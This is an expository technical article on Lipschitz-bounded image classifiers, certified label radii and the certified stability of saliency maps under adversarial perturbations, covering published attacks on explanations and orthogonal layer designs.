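# Lipschitz-bounded networks and certified stability of saliency maps in vehicle and robot perception

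## What a Lipschitz bound, a saliency map and a certificate are

The output of a Lipschitz-bounded neural network cannot change faster than a known rate, called the Lipschitz bound, as its input changes. Engineers build image classifiers this way because the bound lets them prove, with little computation, that small changes to an image will not change the predicted label, even if an attacker chooses those changes. Such a proof is called a certificate. A saliency map shows which pixels a prediction depends on. Developers of cameras for vehicles and robots can use one to check whether a classifier responded to a road sign or to something behind it. The certificate for the label does not cover the map, and it is harder to establish whether the same construction can also prove that small changes to the image will change the map only slightly.

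Suppose a classifier in a car labels an image "no entry", and its saliency map highlights the white bar across the sign. After a change to the image too small to see, the classifier still outputs "no entry", but the map highlights the trees in the background. An engineer would miss the change by checking only the label, and would not know which map to trust after comparing them. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) demonstrates this effect on a photograph of a trailer truck. The label stayed correct, but the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (Gu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports a perturbation of a real "no entry" sign image, of at most 0.07 per pixel value, that left only 3 of the map's 15 highest-ranked pixels in place. The paper does not report whether the label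 changed.

Roughly, a Lipschitz bound on the network's output proves stability for some saliency maps computed directly from output values. Maps computed from derivatives need an additional condition, such as a bound on how fast the derivatives can change.

### Distances, scores and gradients

The input to an image classifier is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length that is added to the first, either deliberately or through lighting or sensor noise. Its size depends on the norm. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. If one value changes by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest are unchanged, the perturbation has size 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞.

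The difference grows quickly with image size. Gu and colleagues used traffic sign images of 48 by 48 pixels in three colours, or 6,912 numbers. A change of 0.07 to each number has an ℓ2 size of about 5.8, so a radius is hard to interpret without knowing its norm.

The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the largest factor by which f can magnify the distance between two inputs. In symbols, L is the smallest number for which

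‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair x, x′.

The function 3x has Lipschitz constant 3, while x² has no finite constant on the whole number line because it becomes steeper without limit. A function with L = 1, called 1-Lipschitz, never moves two points further apart. The condition goes back to 1864, when the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz wrote down a form of it in work on Fourier series, according to the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026).

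A classifier computes a score for each class, and softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest score, and the margin is the highest score minus the second highest. A "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores are Lipschitz. The label itself can't be Lipschitz unless it never changes, because it jumps from one class to another.

The gradient of a score lists its derivatives with respect to each input value, so each entry is the rate at which the score changes as that value rises. If a score has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2, the ℓ2 length of its gradient is at most L at every image. This bound does not limit how sharply the gradient's direction can change between neighbouring images, so the many saliency maps that display the gradient can still change sharply between them.

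### From a margin to a label radius

A certificate is a proof, computed for the deployed model at a given input, that a stated property holds for every perturbation up to a stated size. That size is called the label radius when the property is that the label does not change, and the explanation radius when the property is that the saliency map stays within a stated tolerance. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives a short derivation of the label radius for ℓ2 perturbations.

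Take an image x that the network assigns to class y, and let j be any other class. Add a perturbation δ, and write a for the resulting change in the score of y and b for the change in the score of j. The whole list of scores moves by at most L‖δ‖₂, and these two scores are part of the list, so

a² + b² ≤ L² ‖δ‖₂².

An attacker wants the score of y to fall and the score of j to rise. The gap between them shrinks by b − a, which is at most |a| + |b|. For a fixed value of a² + b², that sum is largest when the two changes are equal in size, and it then comes to √2 times the square root of a² + b². Hence the gap shrinks by no more than √2 L‖δ‖₂. The gap was at least as large as the margin to begin with, whichever rival j one picks, so class y keeps the top score as long as

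‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 L).

For a network with L = 1 and a margin of 0.6, the label radius is 0.6 / 1.414, or 0.424. If the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.4, the worst possible perturbation at that distance lowers the first and raises the second by 0.3 each, so they tie at 0.7. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of this size could change a single value by 0.424, or all 6,912 values of a small traffic-sign image by about 0.005 each, which is a little over one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

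*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) points out that no larger radius can be guaranteed from L and the margin alone, because there is a Lipschitz function for which every inequality in the proof holds with equality. More information about the network can give a larger radius. In their experiments, Tsuzuku and colleagues used a second version of the formula, which replaces √2 L with a separate factor for each rival class. This factor is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, times the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in that layer. The formula also depends on the norm. In ℓ∞, each of the two scores can change by up to L‖δ‖∞, so the radius becomes margin / (2L), with L measured in ℓ∞. Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) prove the general case in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*.

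The radius depends on the ratio of the margin to L, so a large margin alone does not guarantee a large radius. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten and leaves the radius unchanged. Brau and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two classifiers on one photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. ResNet-56, a 56-layer network with no constraint on its Lipschitz constant, has a margin of 10.2 at the photograph, but that margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. For the other classifier, a 1-Lipschitz network, the formula certifies a radius of about 0.24. This implies a margin of about 0.34, roughly a thirtieth of the ResNet's.

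The 0.07 is only an upper bound on the ResNet's distance to the nearest change of label, because Brau and colleagues observed it along a two-dimensional slice through the space of images. The 0.24 is a proven lower bound for the 1-Lipschitz network and covers every direction. The raw numbers therefore understate the 1-Lipschitz network's advantage, though the comparison concerns a single image. The unconstrained ResNet must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 100, since it loses a margin of 10.2 over a distance of 0.07.

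Nearly every feed-forward network built from standard layers has some finite L (attention layers are the exception). A simple way to bound L after ordinary training is to multiply the constants of the layers, but the result is usually far larger than the true value. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' experiments on a convolutional network with ordinary training, the computed bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. When they trained the same architecture to keep its bound small relative to its margins, the ratio fell to 1.42 and the median radius rose to 1.02. This is the reason to fix L in advance through the design of the layers. Whatever the method, the value of L used in the formula must be a true upper bound, because an underestimate inflates the radius and makes the certificate false.

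### Robust and certified, stable and correct

A model is robust at an image if no perturbation up to some size changes the label it assigns. It is certifiable there if a program can prove this. Brau and colleagues stress that neither property implies the other. A network trained on many distorted images may be very hard to fool but offer no way to prove it. A linear classifier has an exact formula for the distance to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. A failed attack on the network is evidence of robustness, but a better attack may succeed, and many past defences looked sound until someone searched harder for an attack.

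A certificate also proves that an output is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently classifies a 30 speed-limit sign as 80, a label radius of 0.4 proves that it will still classify the sign as 80 under any perturbation within that radius. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's label is both correct and certified at a given radius. A saliency map may likewise stay fixed under every small perturbation and still misrepresent what the output depends on, so its faithfulness needs a separate check.

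Formal verification and randomized smoothing can also certify a label. Formal verification encodes the network and the permitted perturbations as a system of constraints and passes it to a solver. For networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, exact verification is NP-complete. Practical verifiers therefore mostly solve a relaxed version, but even that is too slow for a system that must respond in real time. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and takes the majority vote. It works with any base model, but its certificate holds only with a chosen statistical confidence, and higher confidence requires more copies. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one ordinary run, because its output already contains the margin. However, the bound restricts the functions that the network can represent,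 and training it to have useful margins takes effort.

### How saliency maps are made

Saliency methods differ in whether they use derivatives, and this matters more for certification than how the pictures look.

The gradient map uses derivatives most directly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear score, where the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, whose weights are the entries of the gradient. The map shows the absolute values of these entries, using the largest of the colour channels at each pixel. Computing it takes one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the score before softmax, while *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) differentiates the class probability, which also depends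 on the scores of all the other classes. A bound for one version therefore does not carry over to the other without further argument.

Integrated gradients also uses derivatives, but averages them along a straight line from a baseline, usually a black image, to the actual image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) motivates the method with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is responsible for the output. With a baseline of 0, the average derivative along the path is 0.5. Multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. In general, the attributions of all the pixels add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline.

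SmoothGrad makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and averages their gradient maps. It also depends on derivatives, but the averaging changes what one can prove about the resulting map.

Occlusion is a way to measure, without derivatives, which regions of an image are important to a classifier. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered portions of the image and recorded how the classifier's output responded. A region counts as important if hiding it changes the output.

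Class activation mapping (CAM) doesn't need derivatives either. It applies to convolutional networks that average each filter of their last convolutional layer over the whole image and then compute the class scores as weighted sums of those averages. At each position, CAM multiplies each filter's activation by its weight for the predicted class and adds the results, which shows how much that position contributed to the score. Grad-CAM extends the idea to networks without that final structure by taking the weights from derivatives of the score with respect to the activations, so it belongs with the methods that use derivatives despite its similarity to CAM.

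Some experimental evidence suggests that Lipschitz-bounded networks have better-behaved saliency maps. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) included 1-Lipschitz networks in a comparison on CIFAR-10 and found that they gave more consistent explanations for every method tested except Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM. However, consistency here means agreement between the maps of separately trained models, and a high average doesn't provide an explanation radius for any particular image.

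## Stating what a stable explanation means

Researchers produce effects like the one on the trailer-truck photograph by attacking the saliency map directly while constraining the label to stay the same. Because the map can change under a fixed label, it needs its own proof of stability. The attacks also differ in how they define the map and a change to it, so a certificate must specify both definitions.

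### Attacks that move the map and keep the label

Ghorbani and colleagues treat the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker seeks the perturbation that changes the map most, while keeping its ℓ∞ size at most ε and preserving the predicted label. The attacker starts from the original image and takes 300 small steps. Each step moves every input value slightly in the direction that makes the current map less like the original, then cuts back any change larger than ε. At the end, the attacker keeps the image whose map differs most from the original map, among the images that still have the original label.

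The attack has three versions, which differ in how they measure dissimilarity. The top-k version lowers the total importance of the k input values that ranked highest in the original map. The mass-centre version moves the map's centre of mass, which is the average pixel position weighted by importance. The targeted version raises the importance of a region the attacker picks, such as the cloud above the trailer truck.

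A ReLU network's gradient is constant within each linear piece, so the derivative of the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore compute the attack steps on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, and then test the resulting images on the original network.

They attacked SqueezeNet, a small pretrained classifier, on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. They examined gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference image. None of the attacks changed a label or shifted the confidence much. Even random noise disturbed the maps. When each pixel value rose or fell at random by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, less than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on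 average. The top-k and mass-centre attacks disturbed the maps far more than the noise did, and integrated gradients was the most robust to them.

The 30% figure overstates how much the noise visibly changed the maps. Two unrelated rankings of roughly 50,000 pixels would share only about 2% of their top 1,000, so the noisy maps kept some of the original ranking. They also kept their overall shape, although small patches changed. The mass-centre attack moved the shape, and Ghorbani and colleagues found that this displacement matched the visible change better than pixel overlap or rank correlation did.

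For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also measured the angle between the direction that changes the map fastest and the direction that changes the score fastest, and concluded that the two can be perpendicular. A small network with one hidden layer, whose units have perpendicular weight vectors, shows why. Its gradient changes most along a single unit's weight vector, while its score rises fastest along a combination of all the units' weight vectors. An attacker can therefore change the map a lot while barely changing the margin.

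Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the whole map in advance. Write m for the map, f for the network's output and t for the target map. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

‖m(x + δ) − t‖² + γ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖².

The first term moves the map towards the target, the second keeps the entire output close to its original value, and γ sets the balance between them. In one example, the target was a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". In another, a photograph of a dog received the map of a cat. The team tested six saliency methods on the network VGG-16, with 100 images for each. No predicted label changed, and the median change in the output vector was about 0.001. Three other architectures gave comparable results. The perturbations were small, but the formula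 has no term for the size of δ and so sets no fixed limit on it.

A later taxonomy, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), says both teams also broke Grad-CAM, but neither team tested it. It also repeats Dombrowski and colleagues' intuition that explanations break because the gradient map of a ReLU network jumps at the boundary between two linear pieces.

*eXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) describes a more recent attack that needs less access to the network, using only its predictions and maps. The attack finds the image of the runner-up class on which the network is most confident, and faintly blends that image's most salient values into the original. With a blending weight of 3% and a tenth of the salient values, the gradient maps of the vision transformer ViT-B16 changed by 50%, against 24% for Gaussian noise. The percentage is the sum of the absolute differences divided by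 the sum of the original map. For the convolutional network ResNet-18 the figures were 49% and 40%, so the attack changed the maps by only nine percentage points more than noise did. For both networks, average confidence changed by about one percentage point or less. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends map attacks to models such as CLIP, which match images with text. Its attack, X-Shift, uses gradients to shift the heatmap towards a chosen region without changing the prediction.

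None of these experiments used a network with a built-in Lipschitz bound, so they don't measure how fragile the maps of 1-Lipschitz networks are.

### Fixing the map and the perturbations

A certificate for a gradient map must specify which quantity the map differentiates. The gradient of the "no entry" score shows everything that raises this score, including features that raise all the other scores equally and so cannot affect the label. Such features cancel out in the gradient of the margin between this score and the runner-up's. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) argues similarly that a class activation map of one score can miss a perturbation that raises another class's score without changing the label. The attack in that paper retrains the model to produce misleading maps and does not alter the image. A certificate for the margin's map should also specify the runner-up class, because the margin's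 gradient can jump when a perturbation changes the runner-up, even if the gradient of every individual score stays constant.

Softmax probabilities bring in a factor that depends on confidence. With two classes, scores s₁ and s₂, and probability p for the first class, the chain rule gives

∇p = p(1 − p) ∇(s₁ − s₂).

At p = 0.5 the factor is 0.25, and at p = 0.99 it is about 0.01. The raw probability map thus shrinks about 25-fold as the network becomes more confident, even if the gradient of the margin doesn't change. The gradient of the usual training loss, −log p, has the factor −(1 − p) instead. With more than two classes, the gradients of all the scores contribute, with weights that change with the input.

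Normalisation removes a common factor of this kind. Ghorbani and colleagues divide the absolute gradient by the sum of its entries, because a viewer compares pixels with each other and doesn't see the overall scale. Dombrowski and colleagues divide by the gradient's ℓ2 length in their theoretical analysis. Either way, the normalised map becomes unreliable where the gradient is close to zero, since a tiny change can then reverse the gradient's direction. Unlike a proof about the raw map, a proof about a normalised map therefore needs a lower bound on the gradient's length.

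A bound for the signed gradient also holds for the map as it is usually displayed, because taking absolute values and then the largest of the three colour channels never increases the ℓ2 distance between two maps. If the display adds up the channels instead, the bound grows by a factor of at most √3.

The set of perturbations must be defined by a norm and a size, and published attacks and certificates often use very different ones. Random noise of 8 steps out of 255 on each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ2 size of about 12.2. The 1-Lipschitz network in the earlier CIFAR-10 example had a certified label radius of 0.24 in ℓ2. An attack at the larger size doesn't contradict a certificate at the smaller one. *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019) gives the level of detail a reproducible test needs. For a traffic-sign dataset,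 it specifies integrated gradients, the top-k attack with k = 100, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and 50 steps of 1/255.

A perturbation may also change the predicted label. If the map always explains the predicted class, it will then explain a different class, so a large difference between the two maps is unsurprising. It is simpler to always explain the class predicted for the original image and require separately that the label stays the same. A certificate for both properties holds up to the smaller of the label radius and the explanation radius.

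Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, give a formal definition that makes most of these choices explicit. They take a set T of permitted inputs and a loss ℒ, which the user can choose so that its gradient explains any class. The explanation is robust if, for every input value i,

max ∂ℒ/∂xᵢ − min ∂ℒ/∂xᵢ ≤ tᵢ,

where the maximum and minimum range over all of T and tᵢ is the tolerance for that value. The definition doesn't require the label to hold. Wicker and colleagues also define a version in which the image stays fixed and the network's weights vary, to cover attackers who tamper with the model.

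### Measuring how far a map has moved

Let g be the saliency map for the original image and h the map for the perturbed one, each with d entries. Tₖ(g) is the set of the k highest-ranked entries of g, and g_R is the part of g in region R. The table gives a condition for each common way of comparing g and h.

| Measure | Condition | What a proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 change | ‖h − g‖₂ ≤ τ | A bound on the change in the map |
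| Angle | ⟨g, h⟩ / (‖g‖₂ ‖h‖₂) ≥ cos θ | The same bound and the length of g |
| Top-k overlap | Size of Tₖ(g) ∩ Tₖ(h), divided by k, ≥ q | The same bound and the gaps between ranked entries |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 − 6 Σ(rankᵢ(g) − rankᵢ(h))² / (d(d² − 1)) ≥ q | Control over the order of nearly all entries |
| Change per region | ‖h_R‖₂ within τ of ‖g_R‖₂ for every region R | The same bound as for ℓ2 change |

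An ℓ2 bound is the most useful starting point for a proof because bounds on the angle and the regional change follow from it. If the map changes by at most r in ℓ2, and r is smaller than ‖g‖₂, the largest possible angle between g and h is arcsin(r / ‖g‖₂). For a map of length 1, a change of 0.1 can turn it by at most 5.7 degrees, and a change of 0.5 by at most 30 degrees. The tolerance must also be small enough to rule out some pairs of maps. Two maps of absolute values, each normalised to length 1, are never more than √2 apart, so proving that they stay within √2 of each other does not show that the explanation is stable.

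ℓ2 distance ignores position. If a map consists of one bright line that is one pixel wide, moving the line sideways by a single pixel gives the same ℓ2 distance as moving it across the whole image. The top-k overlap falls to zero in both cases. A regional measure registers the short move only if the line crosses a boundary between regions.

Rank correlations are more useful in tests than in proofs. Spearman's correlation, in the table, compares each entry's positions in the two rankings. Kendall's is the share of pairs of entries that keep their order minus the share that swap. Both give weight to the order of thousands of nearly irrelevant pixels, which can change under almost any perturbation. *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity* (2022) points out that Kendall's correlation is not differentiable, so it is hard to optimise in training. It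 proves that, under an assumption about the maps, a higher cosine similarity implies a higher expected Kendall correlation. This supports using cosine similarity as a substitute in training, but a result about an expected value guarantees nothing for a single perturbed image.

Tests often report several measures. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), for example, uses top-k overlap, Kendall's correlation and cosine similarity. *How Good is your Explanation?* compared six, including Spearman's correlation, ℓ2 distance and the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures in small windows. All six gave sensible results when a highlighted spot moved away or noise increased, though ℓ2 and structural similarity varied more between repetitions. The study chose one minus the absolute value of Spearman's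 correlation as its distance. This measure gives a distance of zero between a map and one with exactly the reverse ranking, which would be unacceptable in a certificate.

### Why pixel rankings are hard to certify

Image size strongly affects which of these conditions can realistically be proved. A gradient map for a 224 by 224 image in three colours has 150,528 entries. If its ℓ2 norm is 1, the root-mean-square entry is 1/√150,528, or about 0.0026. The gaps between neighbouring ranks are much smaller. If the entries were normally distributed, the expected gap between the 1,000th and 1,001st largest absolute values would be a little under one millionth.

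The gap between two entries plays the same role here as the margin in the label radius. The top-k set is certain to stay the same only if the map changes by less than the gap divided by √2. For the normal distribution, that limit is about 0.0000006. Real maps often concentrate their importance in fewer pixels, which widens the gaps, but the gap is limited in every map. The 1,000th largest absolute value in a map of length 1 cannot exceed 1/√1,000, or 0.032, because otherwise the top 1,000 alone would give the map a length above 1. A certificate that relies on an ℓ2 bound therefore cannot guarantee an unchanged top 1,000 if it allows the map to change by more than 0.022. Partial overlap is easier to guarantee, because an attacker must close many gaps at once to prevent it.

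A ranking of image regions can withstand far larger changes in the map than a ranking of pixels. The regions don't overlap, and each is ranked by the ℓ2 length of the map within it. When the whole map changes by some amount in ℓ2, the list of regional lengths changes by no more than that amount, so the same gap rule applies. If the region around a road sign has length 0.6 and the next strongest region has length 0.3, the sign's region stays first as long as the map changes by less than 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. This is about 350,000 times the change that the pixel ranking could withstand under the normal distribution.

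Ghorbani and colleagues give another reason why large images are vulnerable. Take a score S = φ(w·x), where w is a list of weights and φ is a smooth nonlinear function. If an attacker changes every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each entry of the gradient changes by a relative amount of approximately

ε ‖w‖₁ φ″(w·x) / φ′(w·x),

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. If w has ℓ2 length 1 and weights of equal size, ‖w‖₁ equals √d. That is 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet image, so the same ε has seven times the effect on the larger one. Their experiments agree, in that the CIFAR-10 maps were harder to attack, although the two datasets also had different networks.

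This argument depends on the choice of norm and map. If the perturbation is bounded in ℓ2 rather than ℓ∞, w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ and the growth with dimension disappears. In this small model, every entry of the gradient also changes by the same factor, so normalising the map removes the change. The relative importance of pixels can change only if the model has at least two hidden units with different weight vectors.

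### A template for the claim

With these choices made, the claim that a certificate should prove takes the following form.

> For the deployed network f, an image x with predicted label c, and every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ r, f also predicts c for x + δ, and D(m(x + δ), m(x)) ≤ τ.

The user must specify the map m, the class or pair of classes it explains, the norm p, the measure of change D and the tolerance τ. A certification method then gives the radius r. The true explanation radius is the largest r for which the second condition holds at a fixed tolerance.

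A claim about a "no entry" sign could use the gradient of the "no entry" score minus the score of one named rival. Suppose this gradient has length 1 at the original image, with length 0.8 inside the outline of the sign and 0.6 outside (the squares add up to 1). By the gap rule, the part inside stays stronger as long as the gradient changes by less than 0.2/√2, or 0.141. If D is the ℓ2 change, τ is 0.14 and r is 0.2 in ℓ2, the claim in plain terms is that no perturbation of size up to 0.2 changes the label or moves most of the map off the sign. The claim doesn't establish that the original map was faithful.

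A successful attack gives an upper bound on the true explanation radius, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If an attacker finds a perturbation of size 0.4 that moves the map beyond the tolerance, the true radius must be below 0.4. If a certificate proves that the map stays within the tolerance for all perturbations up to size 0.05, the true radius is at least 0.05. The gap between these bounds may come from a weak attack, a loose proof, or both. A failed attack or proof gives no bound in either direction.

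An attack can be compared with a certificate only if both use the same network, image, saliency map, norm and tolerance. For instance, an attack computed on a softplus copy of a ReLU network has to be tested on the ReLU network itself before it counts as evidence against that network. If the tested perturbation is smaller than the certified radius but changes the map by more than the tolerance, either the proof or the program that computed the radius contains an error.

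## Building a network with a known Lipschitz constant

A useful label radius needs a small L that is also a true upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Finding the exact constant of a general network is NP-hard, as Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*. Engineers therefore control the constant of each layer and combine these constants into a bound for the whole network.

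The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. If one layer magnifies distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, the two together magnify them by at most 6. For a linear layer Wx + b, the constant is the spectral norm of W, which is its largest singular value and the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. The bias b has no effect because it shifts all outputs equally. ReLU and most other activations have constant 1.

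The product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged and have constant 1. The product is too large because the two layers stretch different directions. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so a stack of orthogonal matrices has a constant of exactly 1, equal to the product. Designers therefore aim for layers with constant 1 and, where possible, orthogonal weights. They also avoid smaller constants, because thirty layers with constant 0.9 would shrink every difference between inputs, and with it the margin, to at most about 4% of its size.

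### Three ways to enforce the bound

The oldest of the three methods adds a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, introduced in 2017, use (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries and I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero only when the columns of W are orthogonal and have length 1. Brau and colleagues show that gradient descent on this penalty, with the right step size, matches a known algorithm for making a matrix orthogonal. Each step turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then more than 0.9999. During training, however, each update for the classification loss disturbs the weights, with time for only a few corrections between updates. The weights end up only close to orthogonal, so the engineer still has to measure L.

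A parameterisation removes this uncertainty in principle. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and the layer applies a formula whose result has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for any θ. In the table, A is θ − θᵀ, and D is a diagonal matrix that holds the row sums of the absolute values of θᵀθ.

| Construction | What the layer computes | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | W = θ / ‖θ‖₂ | Largest singular value is 1 |
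| AOL (almost-orthogonal layer) | W = θD^(−1/2) | All singular values are at most 1 |
| Cayley | W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ | Orthogonal |
| SOC (skew orthogonal convolution) | W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … | Orthogonal if the series is complete |
| BRO (block reflector orthogonal layer) | W = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ | Orthogonal |
| CPL (convex potential layer) | x − (2/‖θ‖₂²) θᵀ ReLU(θx + b) | 1-Lipschitz, with a residual connection |
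| SLL (a refinement of CPL) | x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b) | 1-Lipschitz, with a residual connection |

CPL and SLL keep residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, from raising the network's Lipschitz constant. An ordinary residual block x + g(x) can have constant 2 even if g has constant 1, so the product over twenty blocks can be about a million. CPL instead subtracts a term scaled to keep the block's constant at most 1. With a single hidden unit, it leaves points on one side of a plane where they are and reflects points on the other side across it, which never increases the distance between two points.

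Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because an orthogonal kernel does not guarantee an orthogonal convolution. A Fourier transform turns a circular convolution, in which the image wraps around at its edges, into a separate matrix multiplication at each spatial frequency. The layer can then apply the Cayley or BRO formula to each matrix, but this requires two Fourier transforms per layer in both training and deployment. SOC avoids the transforms, but it has to run its series on every image and stop after a finite number of terms.

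Stopping an approximation early can break the bound. Lai and colleagues cite earlier findings that SOC layers can have a Lipschitz constant above 1 for this reason. They also tested LOT, another orthogonal layer, which uses Newton's method to approximate a matrix square root. With a common random initialisation, the layer was not orthogonal, even in 64-bit arithmetic. BRO does not use such an approximation.

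The third method builds the constraint into the optimiser. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) starts with each weight matrix W orthogonal and keeps it orthogonal throughout training. An ordinary gradient step adds a matrix to W, which would destroy orthogonality. LipNeXt instead multiplies W by the exponential of a small matrix whose transpose is its negative, and such an exponential is always orthogonal. Because the steps are small, the identity plus the next two to four terms of the series usually approximate the exponential well enough. The remaining errors accumulate, so after each pass through the training data the optimiser replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix.

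This update works for matrices but has no known equivalent for convolution kernels. Hu and colleagues prove that a circular convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel just shifts the image and may flip its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. The largest LipNeXt has about 2 billion parameters, compared with 86 million for the ImageNet version of BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network of BRO layers.

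### One layer by hand, and the problem with ReLU

For example, if a Cayley layer has two inputs and the rows of θ are (0.3, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.1), then A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0), and the formula gives a W with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Each row has length 1 and the two are perpendicular, so W is a rotation. Spectral normalisation of the same θ would give a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.18, which would shrink differences in one direction more than fivefold.

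The inputs (1, 2) and (1.3, 1.6) are 0.5 apart, and the layer maps them to (−1, 2) and (−0.5, 2), which are also 0.5 apart. ReLU then replaces the negative entries with zero, so both points become (0, 2) and the later layers produce the same output for each. MaxMin instead sorts each pair of values with the larger first, giving (2, −1) and (2, −0.5), which are still 0.5 apart. GroupSort sorts larger groups in the same way.

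ReLU shortens the gradient in the same way. Suppose the score is 0.6 times the first activation plus 0.8 times the second, so its gradient with respect to the activations has length 1. At the first input, ReLU blocks the gradient of the negative entry, which leaves a length of 0.8. MaxMin swaps the two entries, so the length stays 1. If ten layers each removed a fifth of the gradient's length, about 11% would remain. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot compensate with larger weights as an unconstrained network can.

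The loss of gradient length also restricts what the network can compute. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, but writing it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two weight matrices of norm √2, which gives a bound of 2. According to Brau and colleagues, stacks of norm-constrained layers with ReLU cannot represent |x| while preserving the gradient's length. GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output, although the proof constrains the weights in ℓ∞ and does not carry over directly to ℓ2. A 2025 proof gives the same approximation result for 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU, so ReLU is still usable. LipNeXt instead takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the channels. Combined with a suitable rotation, this can reproduce MaxMin, since the larger of a and b is (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2.

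Preserving the gradient's length also helps with saliency maps, because a proof about a normalised map needs a lower bound on that length. If every layer preserves it, the gradient of a score has the same length at nearly every image. The gradient's direction can still jump where two sorted values tie. Smooth activations would avoid these jumps.

### Training for larger margins

A 1-Lipschitz network can be useless. For example, a network that gives every class the same score on every image has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but its label radius is also 0. An unconstrained network can often lower the usual cross-entropy loss by scaling up all its scores, but a fixed L rules this out, so training must increase the margins in some other way.

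The most direct choice is a hinge loss, max(0, √2 Lε − margin), which is zero once the correct class leads by enough to certify radius ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a standard test radius, the target margin is 0.2. A smoother version subtracts an offset from the correct class's score, divides all the scores by a temperature, and applies cross-entropy. Higher temperatures improve certified accuracy at large radii but reduce accuracy on unperturbed images. GloRo, short for globally robust networks, instead adds an extra class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2 Lε. If the extra class has the highest score, the prediction is not certified at ε, so training with an ordinary classification loss also trains the network to make predictions that can be certified.

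No loss can enlarge every radius indefinitely. If two images with different predicted labels are a distance d apart, their label radii can add up to at most d, because otherwise some image between them would need both labels. Lai and colleagues give a statistical version of this limit, in which a small L restricts how well the network can fit large margins on many training images at once. Their logit annealing loss therefore gives less weight to images whose margins are already large. On CIFAR-100, it achieved a median certified radius of 0.284, compared with 0.258 for cross-entropy. A loss that simply rewarded larger margins reached 0.275, but its radii varied more between images.

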